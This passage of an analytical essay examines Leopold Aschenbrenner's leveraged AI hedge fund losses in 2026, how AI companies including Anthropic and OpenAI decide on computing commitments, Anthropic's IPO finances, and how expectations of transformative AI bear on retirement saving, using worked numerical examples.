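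Several reports confuse these returns with the value of the shares the fund disclosed. Large American investment managers must list certain US-traded holdings every quarter in a filing called a 13F. The value of the fund's listed holdings grew from $0.25 billion at the end of 2024 to $13.68 billion in March 2026, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). It then fell from $20.24 billion in June to $1.58 billion in September, which Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, called a 92% crash in the fund's value.

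The fund had sold most of those shares, so the fall doesn't measure its losses. The earlier growth wasn't all profit either, because the fund also bought shares with loans and new clients' money. A 13F leaves out short positions, private stakes and most shares listed abroad. It counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, which can be many times what the option cost.

### Leverage and the July collapse

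Leverage means investing borrowed money on top of one's own. Suppose a trader has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares rise 25%, she doubles her $100, and if they fall 25%, she loses all of it. If they fall 17%, they are worth $332, which leaves her $32 after repaying the loan, a loss of about two-thirds of her capital.

Her lender will make a margin call before that happens. This is a demand for more collateral, and if she can't provide it, she has to sell shares. Suppose the lender requires her own money to make up at least 20% of the value of her shares. She falls below that minimum after a drop of just over 6%. After a drop of 17%, she has $32 of her own money left, which can support only $160 of shares, so she has to sell the other $172. If the price then recovers completely, her remaining shares are worth $193, and she has $65 after paying her debt. A trader who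 had bought $100 of the same shares without borrowing would have her $100 back.

Something similar happened to Aschenbrenner. An index of chip shares rose about 90% in the second quarter of 2026, then fell more than 20% in July as investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off. He later wrote that the crash had no fundamental cause. The financial blog ZeroHedge, which had mocked the fund for months, disagreed. It blamed too many traders holding the same shares with borrowed money, and said it had noticed the cost of such borrowing soaring in mid-June, in a post reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026).

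On 24 July, when the fund was already losing heavily, Aschenbrenner told clients that it was a particularly good time to add money. The short positions meant to protect the fund were failing to do so. He had shorted the memory maker Micron, which fell about 30%, but SK Hynix and Kioxia, which he owned, fell 55% to 65%. Some of the software and outsourcing shares he had bet against rose 30% to 50%.

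Other traders had worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and were shorting it, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Roytburg (2026), *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Banks demanded more collateral, he sold shares to raise it, and his selling pushed prices down further. He compared this to a bank run. Much of his remaining capital was in private companies, which are hard to sell quickly, and a deal to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake fell through.

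Before the market opened on 30 July, the investment firm Citadel bought a large block of his shares at more than 10% below the market price. NDTV Profit's *Gold Is Dead, Nvidia Doomed, Buy The Mona Lisa* puts the block at roughly $16 billion, so the discount alone cost the fund well over a billion dollars. Some outlets reported that he sold all his listed shares and others that he sold most of them, but he wrote in his letter that he sold half. He also paid off all his loans and closed all his short positions. Some of the shares he sold rose 20% or more that day.

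Many reports put the fund's leverage at about four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, which is probably too high. In November, Aschenbrenner wrote that he had entered July with $1.60 of investments and $1 of short positions for each dollar of capital. At those ratios, a 30% fall in the fund's investments would cost 48% of its capital, and a 20% rise in the assets it had shorted would cost another 20%, for a total close to the actual loss. At four to one, an average fall of 25% would have erased all of the fund's capital, and several of its largest holdings fell much further.

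The fund's size also suggests that he held closer to $1.60 of investments per dollar of capital than four to one. CNBC reported that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion and that about $10 billion remained after the sale. If the $45 billion includes what he bought with loans, then at $1.60 per dollar he had about $28 billion of capital, and losing 67% of it would leave about $9 billion. At four to one, he would have had about $11 billion and kept less than $4 billion.

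The higher figure may be from late July. A fund's leverage rises as its capital shrinks, even if it buys nothing. By 22 July the fund had lost 31% for the month, and unless it had sold a lot by then, its long and short positions together would have been about three and a half times its remaining capital.

### The October sell-off

In September, Aschenbrenner started buying again, this time largely through call options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. It can multiply in value if the share rises, but buyers can't lose more than what they paid for the option and never face a margin call. NDTV Profit reports that the fund spent about $315 million on options that would pay off only if prices rose a lot. If they all expired worthless, a $10 billion fund would lose about 3%.

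AI shares then fell sharply in October. NDTV Profit (2026), citing CNBC's report, said investors feared a slowdown in AI development after comments in September by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. In November they also worried that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would obstruct new data centres, that some companies had borrowed too much, and that Nvidia might help less with financing after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the post.

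Every holding in the fund's September filing lost value. Shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, fell 58% in October. Iren, a bitcoin miner turning to AI, fell 41%, and Nebius fell 35%. The fund had owned $441 million of SharonAI shares. The filing doesn't show whether the fund kept any of its holdings, but if it kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $256 million on them in October, or roughly 2.5% of its capital.

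The fund's total loss could be much larger or smaller, because the filing covers only about a sixth of the fund. It omits the Anthropic stake, which was worth about $5 billion, and shares listed in Asia. No figure for the fund's October return has come out.

### The November letter

Aschenbrenner sent his investors another letter, this one 167 pages long, on 24 November. He admitted that the fund should never have been in danger and blamed the way he had built it. He still thought it should have lost 50% or more in July, given how far AI shares fell. He wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong.

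am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* quotes his new rule in English: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He is hiring a chief risk officer. According to Sen, in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*, he expects that the fund could eventually borrow and sell short again, but less than before.

Judging by one of his own forecasts, he could borrow little under that rule. He gives a 10% chance that governments will shut AI down after a catastrophe, and thinks shares could then fall 80%. A fund without debt would keep a fifth of its money, but one with more than $1.25 of shares per dollar of capital would lose everything. In July he had $1.60. His short positions would probably not have saved him, since a ban on AI would help the software companies he had bet against.

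His other forecasts were bolder than before the crash. He expects three years of AI progress in 2027 alone, superhuman AI researchers by the end of that year, and "full-on superintelligence in 2028". He thinks Anthropic's Claude models will have automated 95% of the company's research by November 2027, a date he got by fitting curves to Anthropic's data and extending them. According to Freedom Bunker, a note in the letter says that nobody has yet rated any task at the highest level of automation, so the last curve is an assumption.

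He also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to reach combined annualized revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That could happen if AI earned about 3% of the $30 trillion that the world pays white-collar workers, or if 50,000 people each spent $20 million a year on AI. He estimates that a typical Anthropic researcher already uses that much, but Anthropic doesn't pay itself for that use, so the estimate is weak evidence of what customers would spend. His own firm, with about 30 employees, spends around $20 million a year in total.

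He forecasts that Anthropic's annualized revenue, based on the final weeks of 2027, will be $1.2 trillion if AI faces few restrictions and $420 billion if it faces heavy ones. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) gives the analysts' consensus for 2027 as $130 billion, but that is revenue for the full year. If annualized revenue grew smoothly from $81 billion in October to $1.2 trillion, the full-year total for 2027 would be about $510 billion, or about four times the consensus. That would require growth of about 78% every quarter. Anthropic grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

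Aschenbrenner is married to Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, though he wrote that they never discuss confidential information about the company. This close connection may help him understand the technology, but it also means that his view of Anthropic is not really an outsider's view.

### Whether only the financing was wrong

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* gives the most favourable explanation of what happened in July. Aschenbrenner had correctly predicted an enormous build-out of chips, memory, data centres and power. He bought SK Hynix shares at about 180,000 won, and they later reached 2.9 million. If he hadn't borrowed, no bank could have forced him to sell hours before a rebound.

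This is true, but the borrowing also increased the gains. Suppose two investors start with $100 each and buy shares that double and then fall 30%. The one who doesn't borrow has $200 at the peak and $140 at the end. The other borrows to hold $1.60 of shares for each dollar of her own, and borrows more at the peak to restore that ratio. She has $260 at the peak and, ignoring interest, $135 at the end. Until the fall she looks like the better investor, although both made the same forecast and bought the same shares. Some of the 439% gain came from borrowing in this way, so it overstates how good Aschenbrenner's forecasts were.

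The portfolio would have been risky even without debt. He estimated that a sounder fund would have lost half its value in July, and in October, when he had no debt, the shares behind his reported holdings fell by a third or more.

A harsher view is that a forecast is a poor guide to investing if an investor who follows it can't survive getting the timing wrong. Elon Musk, who agreed with many of the letter's predictions about AI, wrote that the exact timing of investment decisions "matters immensely". Aschenbrenner had forecast AGI to within a year or so, but his July portfolio could not survive prices moving against him by about a third in a few weeks, and he could not have ruled out such a move from anything in the essay.

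An investor who is right about AI can still lose money if she is too confident in her forecast and stakes too much on it. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked in The Free Press's *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026) that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the stake is 20% of one's money, which then typically grows about 2% per bet. Someone who wrongly believes the chance is 80% will, by the same rule, stake 60%, and her money will typically shrink about 8% per bet, even though the odds are in her favour.

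The harsher view is therefore right about the July portfolio, but it doesn't refute the forecast of AGI. Besides that forecast, he had to be right about which companies would profit, how much of that profit their share prices already included, and when other investors would change their minds. A trader who bets on bond yields has to get that timing right too.

His forecast for AGI gives him reasons both to buy Nvidia shares and to sell them, depending on the timing. He thinks the company may sell more chips in the near term than Wall Street expects. But he also thinks self-improving AI will learn to design chips and write the kind of software that now protects Nvidia from competitors, so the company can't survive in its present form for more than a few years.

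### Why the returns don't date AGI

Suppliers of chips and memory can have a boom whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2045, as long as AI companies keep spending. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2029, and that a boom like that of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance of happening in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. After seeing the boom, she should raise her probability of AGI before 2029 from 50% to about 62%. Her estimate shouldn't depend on whether one fund, using borrowed money, gained 90% or 439% from the boom.

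The fund's losses are even weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. The shares Aschenbrenner sold on 30 July jumped within hours, although nobody had reason to change their AGI timeline that morning. Some of the October fall came from fear that AI companies would voluntarily slow down, which they were considering because their models were becoming dangerous. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but AI shares were still falling in the middle of the month. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* mentions that Anthropic's newly listed shares fell after one of its researchers announced that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

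Share prices also react to Aschenbrenner. In July, traders shorted companies because he had invested in them. SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% when his November letter circulated.

The essay's date of 2027 has not passed yet. The forecast of $1 trillion in revenue will be easier to check at the end of that year, but the companies could miss it by cutting prices to compete with each other, even if their models could do everything he predicted.

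## How AI companies decide how much computing power to buy

AI companies are making a larger bet on the same dates than Aschenbrenner's fund, which bought shares in their suppliers of chips, memory and power. A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a company has to decide in 2026 how much computing power it will use in 2027 and 2028, before it knows what its models will be able to do or how much customers will pay for them.

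Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and expects to earn $100 billion next year. It commits to spending $60 billion on computing, enough to serve $100 billion of demand. If demand grows only fivefold, the company earns $50 billion and can't cover the bill. If demand grows twentyfold, the company has to turn half of it away. The table shows what the company would have left after paying for computing in each case, and what it would have left if it had bought half or twice as much.

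| Computing bill | Demand grows fivefold | Demand grows tenfold | Demand grows twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $20 billion gain | $20 billion gain | $20 billion gain |
| $60 billion | $10 billion loss | $40 billion gain | $40 billion gain |
| $120 billion | $70 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $80 billion gain |

Now suppose the company gives twentyfold growth a 70% chance, tenfold 20% and fivefold 10%. The largest purchase gains $45 billion on average, against $35 billion for the middle one. But it also has a 30% chance of losing at least $20 billion, which would bankrupt a company with only $15 billion in the bank. Such a company would be wise to spend $60 billion, even though it is 70% sure that this will be too little. Cautious buying therefore doesn't show that a company expects slow progress, because the company may be unable to survive a mistake.

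### Why Amodei didn't order a trillion dollars of computing

In their February 2026 interview, Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic was spending less on computing than some of its competitors if he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei answered with similar arithmetic. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and had reached an annualized $10 billion. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To prepare for that, Anthropic would have to commit in advance to spending $1 trillion a year on computing for about five years. Nothing could then save the company from bankruptcy, he said, if revenue came to $800 billion, if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the expected growth came a year late.

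He was more confident about the technology than about the sales. He thought trillions in revenue could take another year or two, and conceivably five, even once the geniuses existed. For example, an AI might invent a cure for a disease quickly, but somebody would still have to test it, get it approved and manufacture it.

This fits his public forecasts better than it first appears. If the geniuses arrive in 2027 and the revenue follows two years later, Anthropic will need enormous capacity in 2029 but won't have to order it until 2027 or 2028. He also told Patel that he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030. Anthropic's purchases for 2027 are weak evidence about whether he believes this.

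Patel pointed out that somebody who thought such revenue was ten years away could have bought the same amount. Amodei said that was not his view, and cited what the whole industry was building. He estimated the industry's computing at 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, tripling each year to around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the industry would then be spending $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which matches his forecast. This assumes the tripling continues. If growth slowed to 50% in 2029, as Todd expects because of limits on chip production, the total would be half as large.

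Patel's better objection was that the geniuses wouldn't need outside customers, because Anthropic could have them do AI research. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. In his example, a company already spending $50 billion a year on research could add $20 billion and get a model only 1.4 times as large. This reply is less convincing if AI can do the research, since the extra computing power would then provide more researchers as well as a larger model. But research brings in no money to pay suppliers until somebody buys the result, so Amodei's point about bankruptcy still holds.

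### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic ran into the opposite problem first. It had planned its capacity for tenfold yearly growth, but Amodei later said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. That rate is equivalent to roughly tripling every three months for a year, since 3⁴ is 81.

Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth from $10 billion in January implied annualized revenue of about $24 billion in mid-May and $68 billion at the end of October. Actual annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter, nearly twice the plan, and $81 billion in October, about a fifth above it. The growth forecast for the year was nearly right, but Anthropic still ran short of computing power because so much of the growth came early.

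Anthropic's shortage of computing was expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than computing under its long contracts. Its operating result fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A $2.0 billion charge for matching donations contributed to the loss, but even with that charge, Anthropic would have avoided the loss if long contracts had supplied the same computing for about $4.4 billion.

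Amodei had told Patel that profit in this industry comes mostly from errors in forecasting demand. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion for computing. Half serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and half goes to research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers spend only $100 billion, the spare computing goes to research and the profit disappears. If they want more than expected, research gets less computing and profit rises. Anthropic's profitable spring may therefore partly reflect how little computing it had left for research.

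### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic had to publish its finances to sell shares to the public. By 10 November 2026, it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all of them for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Reuters had reported $518 billion in September, and MarketWatch had reported up to $807 billion in October. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that these totals aren't directly comparable because they are based on different contracts counted in different ways. Even the largest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects it might pay under contracts without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

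The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than their total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. Payments therefore average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, then about $30 billion a year until 2045.

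Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September. It could therefore have met the first year's commitments even if every customer had left, which the company in the example could not have done.

The danger comes later, because Anthropic must pay for much of the computing power whether or not it uses it, while most of its customers can cut back or leave with little notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that as of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future service, about 1% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers. Anthropic told investors that it had to increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expected its growth rate to fall. It has been offering large customers discounts if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

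Anthropic also gave investors some idea of how fast it expects AI to improve. It warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating its progress, a threshold METR had pressed it about. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the company also cited a research firm's estimate that AI would have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said this was probably too low. Spread over six years, the estimate comes to about 3% of world output each year.

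These statements imply fast progress, but none gives a date for AGI. The warning about acceleration appeared among 88 risk factors, which companies list partly to protect themselves if investors later claim they weren't warned. This one is still more informative than most, because it refers to a threshold in a published safety policy and METR reached a similar conclusion three days later.

### The share sale of 19 November

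Anthropic had planned to go public at $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand let it charge $83. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, and another $26 billion in a private sale, mostly to its suppliers. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

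A good first day of trading is weak evidence of what Anthropic is worth. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), the financial firm Truist studied 32 of the biggest share listings and found that more than half of the companies' shares fell at least 50% at some point in their first year. Buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value also changed before the listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that they thought a fair value was up to $2 trillion in early October, but $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after share prices fell in November. Anthropic closed its first day worth about $1.8 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued.

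Investors could value Anthropic at $1.8 trillion without expecting AGI. If they pay 25 times yearly profit for a mature company, and Anthropic eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need $240 billion in yearly revenue to be worth that much, three times its revenue in October. With the same assumptions, a company with $1 trillion in revenue would be worth $7.5 trillion, so the buyers either doubted that Anthropic would soon reach that revenue or doubted that the money would be much use to them.

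### OpenAI's larger plans

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are less certain. Successive reports have put its planned spending on computing through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, then $856 billion. OpenAI can still change these projections, whereas Anthropic has signed contracts for its $451.6 billion over roughly the same period.

If the $856 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it averages $171 billion a year. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source cited by Reuters. OpenAI declined to comment. If revenue then stayed at $70 billion, the company would have to raise more than $100 billion a year to carry out the plan, not counting what it pays its staff. OpenAI has also been cutting the prices of its cheaper models, which makes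 the revenue harder to reach unless customers use those models much more.

Amodei told Patel that some other companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking. The Decoder (2026) took this as a criticism of OpenAI. OpenAI's plan through 2030 is larger than Anthropic's, but this doesn't show that its leaders expect AGI sooner than Amodei does. They may be more willing to risk bankruptcy, or more confident that investors will rescue them.

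### The argument over a bubble

Sceptics worry that suppliers are lending AI companies money to buy the suppliers' own products, which would make demand look stronger than it is. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and if the sale raises less than 72.5% of the debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. At worst, Broadcom could owe about $43 billion while also losing one of its largest customers.

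Anthropic can also pay for some of its leases by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes that convert into shares. The interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, it rises to 13%, which would add up to $1.7 billion a year to Anthropic's costs. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, thinks guarantees from suppliers may make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

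However, supplier money can't account for most of the spending. Broadcom's notes and the $26 billion private sale come to $68 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's commitments. Other suppliers, including Google and AMD, also provide funding, so suppliers' full share is higher, but Anthropic still has to get most of the money from customers or outside investors. The arrangements would spread the effects of a failure further without making one much more likely.

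Sceptics also worry that customers are paying for activity that produces few results. At Anthropic, for example, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR found that the company's progress had only about doubled. Doubling progress may be worth almost any price to an AI company in a race, but an insurance company that bought the same tools and released slightly more software might decide to spend less. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its coding products is nearing its limit.

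Anthropic can reply that it has had too little computing power to meet demand, so limited supply may explain some of the slowdown. Its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 also makes its finances look weaker than they are. Of that loss, $94.3 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, which became more valuable as the company's value rose. By June it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $132 billion of it.

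Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Serving customers now costs about 15 cents of each dollar they pay. But shortages tend to keep prices high, and Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink when new computing arrives before there are customers to use it. In September it released a model that cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, so customers would have to buy about 67% more tasks to keep revenue level.

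### What ordinary demand could pay for

The following table shows how much revenue computing purchases of different sizes would bring in at the second quarter's ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing. The last column compares that revenue with the roughly $30 trillion a year that white-collar workers earn worldwide.

| Purchase | Computing per year | Revenue per year at that ratio | Share of white-collar pay |
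|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments, year to September 2027 | $71 billion | $147 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's commitments, October 2027 to 2030 | $117 billion | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| The order Amodei said he couldn't risk | $1 trillion | $2.1 trillion | 7% |
| Whole industry in 2029, on Amodei's projection | $3–4.5 trillion | $6–9 trillion | 21–31% |

Anthropic doesn't need AGI to meet its commitments. Its revenue would have to triple from October's level, which could happen even if people only used AI as a tool for work such as coding, legal drafting and customer service. Anthropic could also survive on a lower ratio, since it only needs to cover its costs. A sceptic who expects AGI in 2045 could reasonably think Anthropic will pay its bills, or just as reasonably doubt it, because competitors may force prices down or customers may find cheaper models good enough.

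The industry's total for 2029, however, implies that companies will spend a quarter as much on AI as they pay all their office staff. They would be unlikely to do that unless AI did a large part of the work or produced a great deal that staff never could. That would be transformative AI or something close to it. But the total is a projection, and AI companies can stop increasing their orders for computing power if the revenue doesn't come.

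Even if AGI arrives on time, it might not pay for itself. If several companies had it, competition between them could eliminate most of the profit. Amodei expects profit margins to survive because only a few companies can afford to compete and their models differ, but OpenAI's price cuts show that even a few companies can push prices down.

A deliberate industry slowdown, which Amodei has asked for, would be another risk, because Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. Serving customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing power in the first half of 2026, so the company could sell much of the rest if it did less research. But it would then have to find buyers for more than three times as much of a product that was improving more slowly.

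## Whether to keep saving for retirement

Paying into a pension is useful mainly if the world of the 2050s still works much as it does now. AI companies have made nearly the opposite bet by promising to pay for computing power that they will need only if AI keeps improving. Two well-known people have said that saving for retirement no longer makes sense. One expects everyone to be dead by then, while the other expects everyone to be rich.

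Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the training of general-purpose AI, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a podcast interview with the chief executive of The Atlantic, which Centrum.cz's *Expert na umělou inteligenci přestal spořit na důchod* dates to 21 October 2026, he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 50%. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I do not save for retirement right now." He has a 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, from his years as an engineer at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade. In August 2025, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* had quoted him more bluntly as saying he didn't "expect the world to be around".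 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, didn't expect it to be around by the time he would retire either, but Tangermann does not report that Hendrycks had stopped saving.

Elon Musk gave similar advice on a podcast in January 2026, telling listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He predicted that AI would surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and that everyone would eventually have enough income to buy whatever they wanted. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports him saying that if any of the podcast's predictions came true, "saving for retirement will be irrelevant". That doesn't follow, because AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030 while its owners kept the proceeds. Other people would then get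 a large income only if a government or the owners gave them one.

Musk will be comfortable in old age whatever happens with AI, because he is the world's richest person and, as Barefoot Investor's *Don't save to retire* notes, was briefly its first trillionaire. Soares still has his retirement account from Google, but if the world survives unchanged he will have missed at least ten years of contributions. Many of Musk's listeners have far less to fall back on. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses.

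### Denkenberger's rule

Most people who expect transformative AI soon are less certain than Soares or Musk sound. David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global disasters, suggests a rule for them in *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* Under his rule, they would estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. Someone who puts that chance at 40% and would normally save $10,000 a year would save $4,000 instead.

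Extinction and abundance count the same under the rule, because savings matter little in either case. A person who thinks Soares and Musk might each be right can add the two probabilities.

The rule changes more for younger people. The forecaster in the first section puts the annual chance of transformative AI at 10% through 2030 and 3% after that, which implies a 55% chance that it won't have arrived in ten years and a 26% chance that it won't have in 35. If she is right, a 55-year-old who plans to retire at 65 should save a little over half the normal amount, and a 30-year-old about a quarter of it.

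Denkenberger offered this as a rough draft, and his own early calculations suggested that people should save somewhat more than the rule says. A small model shows why. Suppose a woman works for one period and is retired for the next. Her savings earn no interest, and she will have no other income in retirement. If she were sure of needing the money, she would save half her pay and live equally well in both periods. Now let *p* be the chance that she will need it. She should save until one more dollar in retirement, multiplied by *p*, is worth as much to her as one more dollar now. The share of her pay she saves is then

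*k* / (1 + *k*), where *k* = *p*^(1/*a*).

Here *a* is her risk aversion, which is the same parameter as the aversion to uneven consumption in the interest-rate formula. With half as much to spend, she values an extra dollar twice as much if *a* is 1 (logarithmic utility) and eight times as much if *a* is 3.

| Chance she will need her savings | Denkenberger's rule | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 3 |
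|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 18% |

If there is a 50% chance that she will never need her savings, then under the rule she spends 75% of her pay now and keeps 25% for later. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar would be worth 27 times as much to her in retirement as it is now, and still more than 13 times as much after halving for the chance that she never needs it. So she should save more, up to 44% of her pay.

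The bottom row shows why it makes sense to stop saving altogether only if you are nearly certain the savings will be useless. Even with a 99% chance of that, the more cautious woman saves 18% of her pay, because otherwise she would have nothing to live on in the remaining 1% of cases. A commenter, Ustice, made the same point in a forum discussion, Annapurna (2026), *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them.

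But most people will have some other income in old age, which weakens the argument a good deal. Suppose the woman will also get a state pension worth 30% of her pay. If she were sure of needing savings, she would save 35%. With a 50% chance of needing them, she should save 13% if her risk aversion is 1 and 28% if it is 3. Denkenberger's rule gives 17.5%, which is between the two. She should stop saving once the chance drops below 30% if her risk aversion is 1, or below about 3% if it is 3.

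Soares's decision is easier to defend on these assumptions. If he gave extinction a 60% chance and thought savings would be useless in half of the remaining futures, his chance of needing them would be 20%. At that chance, a person with the 30% pension should save nothing if her risk aversion is 1, and 18% of her pay if it is 3. He could reasonably stop if he has enough already or doesn't much mind being poor in old age. But few people share his estimate. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of extinction within a decade at about 10%. If that were her only reason to save less, the woman in the table would cut her savings from 50% of her pay to 47% if her risk aversion is 1, or 49% if it is 3.

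Young people can also change their minds later, as Denkenberger points out. Suppose a 30-year-old plans to save 10% of his pay until he is 65, and his savings grow 4% a year after inflation. If he saves nothing for five years and then sees that AI has changed little, he can still afford to reach the same total by saving about 13% for the remaining 30 years. If he waits ten years, as Soares has, he will need to save nearly 18% for 25 years, because the required rate rises faster the longer he waits.

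### If AI takes the wages first

So far, we have assumed that savings are useless in every future with transformative AI. Denkenberger doesn't fully accept this. He notes that governments might provide no basic income, or one too small for some people, and that anyone who expects to lose their job to AI soon has a reason to save more.

Suppose the woman without a pension gives transformative AI a 50% chance, and thinks that in half of those futures she would be alive, out of work and without support. That second assumption raises her chance of needing savings from 50% to 75%. She should save 43% of her pay if her risk aversion is 1 and 48% if it is 3, nearly as much as if AI did not exist.

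A worker who expects transformative AI may need to save more than she would have without it, because she could lose her wages long before she meant to retire. If she is 45, expects to work until 65 and live to 85, and has no pension and earns no interest, her 20 years of pay have to cover 40 years of spending, so she saves half her pay. If she learns that AI will take her job for good when she is 55, she has only ten years of pay to cover the same 40 years, so she has to save three-quarters of it.

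Faster growth may reduce the amount people need to save for retirement. Denkenberger expects the cost of living to fall and savings to grow quickly while AI transforms the economy. In the two-period model, a woman with a risk aversion of 3 who was sure her savings would triple would save 32% of her pay instead of 50%. Denkenberger also thinks that someone whose job is about to disappear will gain more from learning to switch quickly to other work than from extra savings.

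In Maresca's model, households compete to accumulate capital, which gives each of them a much stronger reason to save more. But nobody knows whether the income from AI will be divided as the model assumes.

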